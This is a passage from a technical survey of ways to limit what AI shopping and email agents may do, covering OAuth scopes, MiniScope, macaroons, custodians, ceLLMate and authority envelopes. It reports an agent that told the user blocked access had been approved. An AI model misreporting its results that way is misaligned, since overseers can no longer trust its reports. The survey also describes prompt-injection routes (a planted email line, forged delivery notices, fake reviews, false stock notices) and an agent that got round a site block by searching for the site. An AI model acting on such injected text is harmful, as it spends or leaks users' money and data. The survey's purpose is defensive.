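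The paper also describes drawbacks. Users would have to authorise the agent separately at each service, and the identity provider could see which services the agent visits and build a profile from that. A user might approve a faulty translation of their own instructions, or an attacker might influence the model that writes it. The shop must also enforce the limits, because the signature proves only that the user agreed to them.

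South's later OpenID Foundation paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one agent acts promptly for one user within a single organisation's systems, but it finds gaps in other cases. An agent working overnight may need a permission when the user isn't there to grant it. Agents that hand tasks to other agents need a way to pass on less authority at each step, which some tokens let their holder do without contacting the issuer. The paper also finds no popular protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. That would be a problem for a household where both adults can change the shopping list but only one has agreed to share a mailbox.

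For the overnight case, the paper suggests Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, doubt that a method relying on human approval can keep up with autonomous agents. Their objection is serious for a company running thousands of operations an hour, but less so for a weekly grocery order, which might produce one such request a month.

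### Drafts at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has many proposals for agents but no finished standard. Minutes of its OAuth group's June 1 meeting record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, which a participant had found and sorted using Claude (IETF, 2026). Seven of them were about how delegation should work, and the group discussed whether to combine those seven or if it was too early to do so.

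Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft lapses unless someone renews or replaces it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed a way for agents to act on behalf of users. South's paper cited it as a model for putting both identities in one token, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further, because an IETF working group on software identity has adopted it. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April and described it as an architecture assembled from existing standards, with its security sections still to be written.

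Newer individual drafts also combine existing parts. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) combines user consent, key-bound tokens and token exchange without adding new kinds of token data. Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. The parts are largely available, but services lack an agreed way to put them together. Even OAuth 2.1, which MCP requires, was still a draft in March 2026, when the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* listed its fifteenth revision.

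### MiniScope: finding the smallest sufficient set

Someone still has to choose which of today's scopes an agent needs. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, a system that calculates which ones to grant. It sits between the agent and the user's accounts and holds the real credentials, so the agent can reach a service only through MiniScope. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan listing the methods it wants to call.

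MiniScope first uses each service's public documentation to list the methods that each scope allows and arrange the scopes into a hierarchy. It places scope A below scope B if B allows every method that A allows, plus others. Scope names can be misleading. In Microsoft's Outlook, `Mail.Read` looks like a smaller version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, but its list of methods isn't a smaller part of the list for `Mail.ReadWrite`.

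It then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. The problem is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation in which each scope is either chosen (1) or not (0):

```
minimise:    the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
subject to:  for each method in the plan, at least one
             chosen scope allows it
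             x(v) = 0 or 1
```

Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately can give a worse result than choosing scopes for the whole plan at once. Suppose a plan needs two methods. One scope covers the first and allows three methods in all, another does the same for the second, and a third scope covers both and allows four. Picking separately gives the first two scopes, whose counts add up to six, while the solver picks the third, which allows four. Such overlaps are common, and in Google Calendar 24 of 37 methods come under more than one branch of the hierarchy. When the user has already granted some scopes, the solver keeps them and adds the scopes with the lowest total count.

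If the plan needs a new permission, MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or always. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to answer an email about an event. The email contains a line telling the agent to delete the message after replying. The revised plan includes deletion, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

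#### How well it worked

The evaluation used ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, with between 32 and 247 methods each. Language models wrote the test requests because the researchers had no suitable records from real users. The evaluation compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the scopes. Three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the smallest sufficient set 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually chose scopes that allowed too much. On requests spanning several services, GPT-5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and those chosen by the open model Qwen3-30B allowed 2.19 times as many.

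The comparison treated the solver's own answers as correct, so no model could score higher. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may choose scopes better. The time and price figures depend less on either point. For the most complex requests, an agent took 4.91 seconds without MiniScope, 5.23 with it and 20.5 with a model choosing the scopes, excluding any wait for the user. The model also used about 50,000 extra tokens of text per request, which cost about six cents, while the solver can run on the user's own device.

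Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors in use and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read mail but requested permission to modify and delete it, which allowed 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Gmail connector requested access to only those 32. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, which its read-only functions didn't use. The finding shows that developers can request too much access even when a narrower scope exists, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these connectors since 2025.

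To estimate the burden on users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests for several kinds of user. Depending on the user's habits, 18–60% of requests led to a prompt, or one to about three prompts a day for someone who makes 500 requests in that time. A simulated cautious user saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each method separately. No real people took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would read the prompts.

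#### What the calculation leaves out

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's task. If an attacker has altered the plan, the solver finds the minimum permissions the attacker needs, and only the user can stop the attack. An attack that stays within scopes the user has already granted produces no prompt. Zhu and colleagues say the system does not guarantee protection against such attacks, which are the main worry for the household. For example, an agent allowed to read delivery notices can open a password-reset message with the same method and scope.

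The cost measure has a related weakness, because it counts methods and doesn't account for how much data each one reaches. Google Calendar has one read-only scope for public events and another for events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope merges them because they allow the same methods, although most people would care a lot which one an agent had. It would also treat permission to read one shop's messages the same as permission to read all messages, if both used the same methods.

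### Can anyone list an agent's needs in advance?

OAuth scopes are designed for applications whose actions are known in advance. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents are different, because they can come up with actions that nobody listed in a scope, and a token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. If an agent is ordering cat food and it is out of stock, the agent might look at a past order, write to the seller or try a different shop. Scopes that covered every possibility would give the agent access to almost the whole account.

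Ibrahim and Li propose limiting which resources an agent can access instead of which actions it can take, much as South and colleagues recommend. An agent could edit proposals but not budgets, however it made the edits. They also attach conditions that the service checks at each request, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be inside a company's network. Resource limits work well where the account already has suitable divisions, such as folders. A mailbox puts the shop's messages and the bank's in one inbox, and Gmail's scopes can't separate them. Resource limits also do little to control purchases. The shop's order system is one resource, so an agent with access to buy one bag of cat food can also buy forty.

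Asking for permissions as they are needed, as MCP and MiniScope do, avoids the long list, but the user has to be available to judge each request. South warns that people who face many such requests begin to approve them by reflex.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work like planning a holiday, where the user can't predict which services the agent will need. The weekly order needs the same few actions each time, so the objection is weak there. If something unexpected does come up, a refusal leaves the household short of cat food for a few days, and the user can then decide whether to extend the grant. For routine tasks, that inconvenience is usually a better risk than giving an agent access to the whole account.

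Even a complete list of actions would not show whether a particular action serves the user's purpose. The household's list includes placing orders, which covers an order for the wrong cat food. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth does not map its scopes to an agent's abilities, and they regard checking an agent's intent as an unsolved research problem.

### Why services offer coarse scopes, or none

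Finer permissions mean more decisions for users. Slack has 84 scopes for its 247 methods, and few people could say which ones an agent needs. Even with that many, Slack's usual permission to send messages covers everyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues could have designed MiniScope to limit messages to particular recipients, but they kept its default permissions coarse because they expected users to tire of detailed requests and approve everything.

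Detailed rules also take a lot of work to build and maintain. South and colleagues note that they become long when there are many resources and possible actions, and that each service needs its own. In Gmail, limiting access by sender would affect every feature that returns a message. Conventional email programs need the whole mailbox, so Google had fewer customers for narrower access before agents arrived.

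An online shop has even less reason to offer scopes. It would have to build an ordering interface for outside software and take responsibility for mistakes made through it, and customers who order through an agent don't see the shop's advertising or suggestions. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that a large shop may prefer to keep agents out. If a shop provides no interface, OAuth can't be used to give an agent limited access, and the agent can only use the website as a customer would.

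## Tokens that can be narrowed after they are issued

An OAuth access token keeps the scopes it had when the authorization server issued it. To give an agent less access, the household's software has to ask that server for another token, and the server may not offer narrower scopes. A capability token specifies what its holder may do, and in several formats the holder can add restrictions to a copy and pass it on without contacting the issuer.

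### What a capability does about the confused deputy

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the user supplied the file's name and the compiler supplied the permission. A capability token combines the two by naming both the object and the permitted action, so nobody can use it on a different object.

The confused deputy problem is avoided when whoever picks the target must also supply the authority to use it. Suppose two adults share an agent, but only the first has given it access to a mailbox. The second asks for a summary of a message in that mailbox. If the agent's software uses only the tokens that came with the request, it can't open the mailbox. If the software instead keeps everyone's tokens together and lets the language model choose, the model can use the first adult's token to summarize the message for the second.

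A token also can't prevent misuse of an action that it permits. Suppose the shopping agent's token allows orders from one shop but doesn't specify a delivery address. A forged delivery notice can still give the agent an address, so the agent is a confused deputy for every detail that the token leaves open. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a design for agent tokens, treats harmful use of permitted tools as a problem that the token can't address.

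### Building a macaroon

The best-known token format that a holder can narrow is the macaroon. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed it as a replacement for ordinary login cookies and access tokens. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature made with HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

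Suppose an online marketplace takes orders for many shops and issues macaroons to its customers. The household wants to limit its agent to one shop, $80 an order and seven days:

```
S0 = HMAC(root key, "id = 58213")
S1 = HMAC(S0, "shop = Corner Pantry")
S2 = HMAC(S1, "order total <= 80 USD")
S3 = HMAC(S2, "time < 2026-12-12 09:00")
```

The marketplace keeps the root key secret and computes S0. It gives the user's software the identifier and S0, which together allow any order on the account. The software adds the three conditions, using each signature as the key for the next. The agent then receives the identifier, the conditions in plain text and only the last signature, S3.

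The agent can add a fourth condition, such as `item = cat food`, by using S3 as the next key. It can't remove the time limit, because it would need S2, which it can't calculate from S3. If it changes 80 to 800 in the text, the signature no longer matches. Adding a new condition that allows $800 doesn't help either, because every condition must hold. This depends on the agent never seeing S0, so the user's software has to keep the original token out of the agent's files and memory.

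When an order arrives, the marketplace checks it in three steps:

1. It uses the identifier to find the root key.
2. It recalculates the chain from the conditions in the token and compares the result with the signature.
3. It tests each condition against the order and the current time, and refuses the order if it can't confirm one of them.

The third step limits which restrictions a user can add. If Gmail issued macaroons, the household could write "messages from this shop's domain only" into one, but Google would still have to build that check. A limit on the number of orders would also require the marketplace to keep count.

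Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be a condition that someone other than the service confirms. The household might, for example, require approval from its own app. The user's software creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the macaroon, one for the marketplace and one for the app. The app's copy comes with the condition to check. If the condition holds, the app uses the key to sign a second, short-lived macaroon, and the agent presents both macaroons to the marketplace. The marketplace decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second signature, so it needs no prior arrangement with the app.

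### Who can check a token

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also forge one. The marketplace therefore can't let an independent shop check its macaroons without trusting the shop to issue them too. Two later formats, Biscuit and UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), avoid this by using public-key signatures, which one party makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

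A Biscuit is a sequence of signed blocks. Each new block can add restrictions, written in a small logic language, and a service can check the whole sequence locally, as *Vouchsafe* (2026) notes. Prakash describes a UCAN as a set of signed tokens nested inside one another, with the parties named by decentralized identifiers. Some of these identifiers contain the public key, while others have to be looked up, which Prakash says usually involves a blockchain.

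| Token | Who can check it | Does checking work offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The issuing service, or anyone it trusts with the root key | Yes, for whoever has the root key |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes |
| UCAN | Anyone with the signers' public keys | Yes, if the identifiers contain the keys |

An offline check can confirm a token's signatures and expiry date, but not whether the user has since revoked it or another agent has already spent the money. *AGENTCAP* (2026), another design for agent tokens, therefore lets any service check the signature offline but sends each action through a gateway that tracks revocations and the number of calls remaining.

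Public-key signatures used to take a lot of computing time. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. In Prakash's tests on a recent laptop, checking a Biscuit that had passed through five agents took less than a millisecond. The extra time may matter to a company whose agents hand over work constantly, but not to a household placing one order a week.

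### Passing work to a second agent

The shopping agent might delegate the cat food purchase to an agent that compares prices. With OAuth token exchange, the shopping agent would have to request a narrower token from the authorization server. With a macaroon, it can copy its own token, add the restrictions `item = cat food` and `order total <= 25 USD`, and hand over the copy. It keeps the original for the rest of the order.

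*AGENTCAP* requires such a copy to keep the same action and resource as the original token. Its call budget can't exceed the original's, and it can't expire later. It must also allow fewer further handovers, so the chain of handovers has to end.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that cryptography can stop an agent from widening a token, but choosing the right permissions may still depend on a model. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), a system for groups of agents inside an organisation, uses both a model and cryptography. A small language model matches the user's request to descriptions of the available permissions. A central server then puts the closest matches into a macaroon, which each agent narrows before passing it on.

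On collections of more than 3,100 operations, this matching found every permission a request needed about 91% of the time, while granting over 99% fewer unnecessary permissions than a system that passes on everything the user has. Roughly one request in eleven would lack a permission it needed, which is safer than granting too much but would be annoying in a weekly order. Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for token exchange. But a request in the full prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, including about 10 seconds for the language models. Services also have to send each macaroon back to the central server for checking, so only the narrowing works offline.

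Prakash tested AIP, which uses Biscuits for chains of agents, with 600 attempts to break its rules, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool that the token didn't allow. AIP rejected all 600, while ordinary signed tokens stopped two-thirds. The tests show that the format enforces its own rules, but they didn't cover whether prompt injection could lead an agent to misuse a valid token.

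Neither kind of narrowing handles a limit that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within the limits of their tokens, but the user gets two items. AIP has the same gap because its budget is a ceiling written in each token, and nothing adds up the spending.

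Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it buys. Checking the limit and reserving part of it must happen in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last item. A repeated attempt should carry the same identifier as the first, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. This works less well for agents than for ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may change the basket or try another shop, and the second attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

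The survey also describes how a limit can be lost before any agent receives it. Suppose a user allows one summary to go to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the recipient or content. The mail service would check this credential properly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Under Zhou and Zhang's test, the translation of a user's policy into credentials and checks is sound only if the policy allows every effect that the credentials and checks allow.

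### Leaving the credential with a custodian

An agent that holds a narrowed token can still leak it. A separate program, called a custodian, can instead keep the real credential and perform permitted operations for the agent. MiniScope, the system that chooses OAuth scopes, works this way.

A custodian doesn't need new features from the account service. For example, a custodian with a broad Gmail token can pass on only the shop's messages. This makes a custodian more practical than a macaroon for the accounts people have now.

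The simplest kind of custodian adds the credential to requests as they pass through. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare that runs a small proxy beside each agent. The proxy holds the keys, sends requests only to approved destinations, and limits their number and size. The design followed an internal audit that found credentials scattered through settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read.

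As with a password manager, hiding the credential doesn't reduce what it permits. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's credential vault with 16 probes. An agent's program could use a GitHub account through the vault, and none of the probes found the secret in the program's environment, files or requests to other sites. But the danger from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15 on the researchers' own risk scale.

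The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol ties the custodian to specific operations. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, divide the work as follows:

1. The agent proposes an exact operation, such as an order with its items, total and address.
2. The user's device displays it. If the user approves, a passkey (a login key that stays on the device) signs a hash of the operation together with a random value that works only once.
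3. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the stored credential with a key derived from the same passkey, and places the order.
4. The agent receives the result but never the credential.

If the agent changes the address after step 2, the hash no longer matches and the custodian rejects the request. The user can approve a single use, a set number of uses or a standing permission with an expiry date. In the researchers' benchmark, a call took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of a passkey device and left out the time a person needs to read and approve the order, which would be by far the longest part.

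In this design, the custodian can use the credential, so anyone who takes control of the custodian while it is running can steal the credential. Yu and colleagues suggest running it in protected hardware to reduce that risk. The custodian must also run where the agent can't alter or restart it. The user's device has to show the whole operation accurately, and the description of the operation has to include every detail that matters. If an order's address is missing, for example, the agent could fill it in after the user has approved the order.

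*CapSeal*, by Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), puts a similar custodian on the user's own computer. The custodian makes web requests in a fixed format and runs commands on remote computers over SSH for the agent, and it keeps a record that reveals tampering. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection. With a local custodian, the user doesn't have to trust another company with the mailbox, but does have to keep the custodian running and secure.

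### Why adoption has been slow

It is unclear whether any large consumer service accepts macaroons, Biscuits or UCANs from a customer's agent. CAPMAS includes a proxy that checks the macaroon and then translates the request for services that don't support the format. Security Boulevard's *Cloud Series* (2020) describes a commercial identity product that offers macaroons with OAuth scopes. But that product is a tool for building login systems, and it doesn't show that any shop or email provider lets customers narrow their own tokens.

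Birgisson and colleagues write that an older alternative to cookies, flexible credentials based on public keys, also saw little use online. They suggest that these credentials were too slow, too complex or too dependent on coordination between organisations. Macaroons solved the speed problem, but in a 2024 presentation Madden still listed reasons to avoid them, including the lack of a standard and a main software library that few developers like.

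Coordination is harder still when agents work across companies. Otsuka and colleagues find no standard in use for checking a chain of several delegations, and report that current agent identity products use incompatible credential formats. Many services also lack simpler protections. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers in which none required authentication.

Services could adopt macaroons gradually by using them as OAuth tokens. Madden describes a version in which the conditions use OAuth's existing fields for scope, recipient and expiry. When a service checks a token with the authorization server, the response reflects the added conditions. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) similarly proposes building on MCP and OAuth to introduce credentials that are held in hardware and whose limits a person signs. With either approach, the service still has to decide which conditions it will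 check, and a shop that gains little from offering scopes also gains little from this.

A service can also limit agents without putting the limits in a token. Ibrahim and Li store each delegation as a relationship in the service's own permission system, such as "this agent may read this folder for this user until Friday". The service checks these relationships at every request, so a change takes effect without replacing a token. This suits a company that already manages permissions this way. For a household, the shop and the email provider would each have to build such a system, and neither could read the limits recorded by the other.

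## Restricting an agent that uses the website itself

If a shop has no connector, the agent has to use the same pages as a customer. Browser products often let the user choose which sites an agent may visit, but on an allowed site the agent can still do anything the account allows. A finer limit has to distinguish between actions within the site, which software can do in the user's browser before a request is sent or at the shop when it arrives.

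### Why rules about clicks fail

An agent with a Gmail connector calls named operations, such as sending a message, and a rule can allow or forbid each one. A browser agent has only general actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE* that the same click can read an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule about screen positions is useless because the spot that holds "Save for later" today may hold "Buy now" after the shop adds a banner or the user resizes the window. Rules about button labels are a little better, but "Confirm" might confirm an address on one page and an order on the next.

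Blocking one route to a page doesn't work well either. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent off Hacker News, a discussion site, by forbidding it to open the site's address directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An attacker can also change a page after the agent reads it but before it clicks, so a check on the button may already be out of date.

### How ceLLMate checks requests

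Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks the HTTP requests that an agent's clicks produce, rather than the clicks themselves. An agent can reach the order button in many ways, but it can't place the order until the browser sends the shop a request. A request's meaning is also more stable than a click's. On GitLab, a site for storing software code, posting data to the address `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the account, wherever the button is on the screen.

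The extension gets these meanings from an agent sitemap, a file that lists a site's security-relevant requests and gives each one a name and a description. The site, or a third party the user trusts, also writes policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. The paper's example is Amazon. For the household's shop, part of a similar sitemap might look like this (GET fetches a page and POST sends data):

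| Request | Meaning | Policy for the weekly order |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /cart/view` | View the basket | Allow |
| `POST /cart` | Change the basket | Allow |
| `POST /checkout/place-order` | Place the order | Allow if the total is $80 or less |
| `POST /account/addresses` | Add a delivery address | Deny |

A request may not contain everything a policy needs. For example, Amazon's basket total appears only on the checkout page, so the sitemap identifies the part of the page that displays it. The extension reads the total there and stores it, because the page is gone by the time the order request is sent.

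### The $80 order under ceLLMate

The weekly order would go through these steps:

1. The user asks the agent to reorder the three items from a named shop for at most $80.
2. A language model that has seen only this request works out which sites the agent needs. If the user hasn't named a site, ceLLMate should grant no access.
3. The model reads the descriptions of the shop's policies, picks the smallest sufficient set and fills in the amount.
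4. The user sees the chosen policies and the $80 figure, corrects them if necessary and approves them. They then stay fixed until the user changes them.
5. The extension checks each request the agent's browser sends, and blocks the order if the last total it read was above $80.

The approved policy is short:

```json
{
  "domain": "shop.example",
  "selected_policies": {
    "view_shopping_cart": {},
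    "update_shopping_cart": {},
    "purchase_amount_leq": {"maxAmount": 80}
  },
  "allowed_domains": ["images.shop.example"]
}
```

The model chooses the policy before the agent opens any web page, so no page can influence the choice. A forged delivery notice might still lead the agent to try to add a new address, but the extension would block the request.

ceLLMate can also count matching requests and block any beyond a set number, which stops an agent from getting round the cap with several smaller orders. The paper doesn't describe a counter that resets every week, so the household would probably have to approve a new policy for each order.

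The agent can also exceed the cap by changing a quantity and checking out before the page updates, because the extension then checks the old total against the cap. Amazon disables its checkout button until the new total appears. For sites that don't, Meng and colleagues added a small program that slows the agent down.

The cap limits only the amount, so an $80 gift card in the basket would satisfy the policy above. To block it, the shop would need to add the type of item to its sitemap and write a condition for it. Access to a mailbox is harder to restrict. ceLLMate can block requests from leaving the browser, but it doesn't edit the responses, so an agent allowed to open the inbox sees the bank's messages alongside the shop's.

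### How well it worked

WASP is a benchmark that tests web agents against prompt injection. When Meng and colleagues repeated its ready-made attacks, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. Because these attacks were weak, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent completely, and wrote scripts that directly carried out the benchmark's 12 GitLab attacks. These included deleting projects and giving an attacker access to the account. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue (a report of a problem) and to upvote one, so the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

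The researchers left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, most of which make the agent post abusive or fraudulent comments. The user has allowed the agent to comment there, and ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with ceLLMate, shows how much the sitemaps contribute. The study tested its own system, COBRA, which uses a modified version of ceLLMate's request filter, against 21 WASP attacks. When the filter checked only whether the task allowed a site, it stopped the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. With ceLLMate's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, it stopped all 19. The other two attacks put harmful text into a permitted request.

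The extension slows browsing slightly. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. Agents usually spend much more time waiting for the language model.

Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. Meng and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, and two researchers had worked out the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. Each model chose exactly that set more than 94% of the time in every category. On 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the details right 81–97% of the time. This range is more relevant to an $80 cap. In one error, the user asked for a sofa under $300 to be added to a wish list, and the model chose the policy for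 adding items to the shopping basket.

### Whether sites will cooperate

All this depends on someone writing a sitemap for the shop. Meng and colleagues think sites will do it, because developers want to protect their customers and already maintain similar files, such as a Content Security Policy, which tells a browser which scripts a page may run. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, uses the same example to argue the opposite, since sites have adopted that policy slowly and incompletely. Meng and colleagues themselves doubt that many sites will soon offer MCP connections, and note that most of the web took about two decades to adopt encryption. A sitemap takes less work than a new interface, but they wrote their GitLab sitemap, which covered 51 operations, by hand.

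A sitemap also needs upkeep. If the shop adds a second order form and nobody lists it in the sitemap, ceLLMate doesn't protect it. If the shop redesigns its checkout page, the extension may no longer find the total. Meng and colleagues suggest that developers attach a permanent label to elements like this.

Outsiders could write the sitemaps instead, as volunteers write the lists that ad blockers use. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that explores a site and drafts a sitemap. Without human corrections, its drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 general web tasks and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks. Someone still has to review each draft, because a policy can't restrict a field that the sitemap leaves out.

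In Chrome, Google (2026) is testing WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a page offer agents named functions, such as `checkout`, with defined inputs. A rule can refer to a named function much more easily than to a click. But WebMCP only describes what a page can do, so an agent can still ignore the function and press the ordinary button.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish a file of rules for agents. A shop could forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit how often they may submit a form or require a person to confirm a purchase. The shop's developers know what each button does, so the rules avoid much of the difficulty of working out what a click will do. The agent's software can check the rules before each click but isn't forced to. The shop also writes the rules for its own purposes, so they wouldn't include the household's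 $80 limit.

Marro and colleagues expect shops and booking sites to welcome such a file, because they earn money when an agent completes a purchase. They expect sites that depend on advertising to be less keen. Amazon's efforts to keep agents out suggest that some large shops won't welcome it either.

### Where the agent's information came from

ceLLMate doesn't track where the agent got the information behind a request. Suppose a planted review persuades the agent that the household's usual cat food has been recalled and that a $60 brand is the safe replacement. The order is under $80, goes to the home address and uses only permitted requests, so the extension allows it.

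*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by having the site mark each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. The agent sees a placeholder instead of the review, and can pass the hidden text to a second model that has no tools. If the agent reads the review directly, the software treats all the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by the review, and asks the user before any click that could change something on a trusted site. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks on 28 purpose-built websites, and agents using it completed 67–86% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. Like ceLLMate, it needs sites to cooperate, but they have to label the parts of their pages instead of listing their requests.

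Iqbal's system, INTACT, works without the site's cooperation. It records which company's script created each part of a page and shows the language model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't direct a click on the checkout button. The agent may take only the actions that an element allows, and the user has to approve any action on third-party content. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, and those could do no more than produce a request for approval. With a conventional planner, 73.1% got through. INTACT can't replace a spending limit, because it detects that a button submits a form but not that submitting it spends $95.

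*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a coarser check, which controls the movement of data between sites. The paper reports that this adds only 2–6% to running time. The check could stop an agent from carrying mailbox contents to a stranger's site, but Zverev and colleagues point out that it misses attacks within one site, such as posting private account details in a public review.

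COBRA addresses a related weakness. An instruction such as "if the usual cat food is out of stock, buy the large bag" permits either of two purchases, and an attacker can trigger the wrong one with a false stock notice. COBRA writes the whole plan before the agent sees a page. It can't check whether the stock notice is true, so it sets separate limits on what the agent may buy on each branch of the plan. In Zingrillo and colleagues' own tests, it stopped all 199 attacks and wrongly blocked four of 138 legitimate runs.

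Planning without seeing the pages makes agents less capable. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% when working normally and 39% inside COBRA.

### The authority envelope

The account service can also check requests against a list of what the user's task allows, which Hossen calls an authority envelope. In all 73 attack runs in Hossen's experiments, undefended agents gave outsiders access that the task had never named. The service-side check stopped all 70 attacks and still allowed all 73 legitimate requests.

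The envelope lists the grants that a task allows. When a program asks for access to an account, the envelope lists the program and the account. When a service is to send billing events to a web address, the envelope contains that address. The service completes a request only if its details match the envelope. For access requests, it takes those details from its own record of what the program asked for, so the agent can't misdescribe the request. If the task is only to summarise a page, the envelope is empty and the service refuses every grant.

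An envelope has to be specific to work. When Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account, the service caught the error only because the envelope named the account as well as the program. Hossen's version isn't specific enough, because it doesn't compare the scope of the access with the user's task. A program could therefore request more access than the user had in mind.

The service was a simulation on Hossen's computer. It had no login step, treated every request as coming from the agent, and recorded approvals without issuing real credentials. Many real services ask users to log in again before a sensitive change, which might have stopped some of the attacks even without an envelope.

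The experiment also avoided the hardest practical problem, writing the envelope. In some runs Hossen supplied it by hand. In others a simple program extracted it from the task, but that program recognised only two sentence patterns and returned an empty envelope for anything else. If a household told its agent to "keep the house stocked", the shop would refuse every order. Hossen accepts this limitation and expects users to restate the task with the details.

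For a weekly order, the user could enter the items, the address and the $80 limit on a settings page at the shop. This takes a few minutes and leaves little to interpret, but the shop has to build the page. The agent's provider could instead work out the limits from the user's instructions and send them to the shop. It would have to do this before the agent read any outside text, and each mistake would either block an order the user wanted or allow one they didn't. Hossen's check looks for exact matches, but the price of a basket changes from week to week, so the check would also have to accept ranges. An organisation whose agents use its own systems controls both, so it could adopt envelopes much sooner than a shop and its customers could.

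The service should also tell the user directly what it refused. In two of the 53 runs where the service blocked an access request, the agent reported that the access had been approved.

### Access levels for each agent

A service can apply an envelope only if it knows that an agent is using the account. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes giving each agent its own login. The user assigns the agent a high, medium or low level of trust and chooses which personal details each agent may see. A separate authorization service then creates a temporary key and gives it to that agent once.

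To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website, using the same HMAC function that signs macaroons. The website gets the key from the authorization service, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It then applies the user's settings for that agent. A session lasts two hours for a high-trust agent, one hour for medium trust and five minutes for low trust, after which the agent has to log in again.

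Kim and Kim built a website and tested each condition five times. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address, but the site blocked its access to the phone number. The site also rejected incorrect keys and ended sessions on time in every trial. Everything ran locally, and the only purchase was simulated.

The design lets a shop distinguish the agent from its owner and end the agent's session without logging the owner out. But its levels control which data an agent can read, while the household mainly needs to control what the agent buys. In the mock purchase, the agent retrieved the user's card details and typed them into a form. An ordinary shop can charge a saved card without showing the number to anyone, which is safer. Kim and Kim's login would be more useful to the household if the shop combined it with an envelope for each order.

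### Browser or service

| | Check in the browser | Check at the account service |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The user installs it, and the site or a third party writes a sitemap | The service builds it, and the user or the agent's provider supplies the limits |
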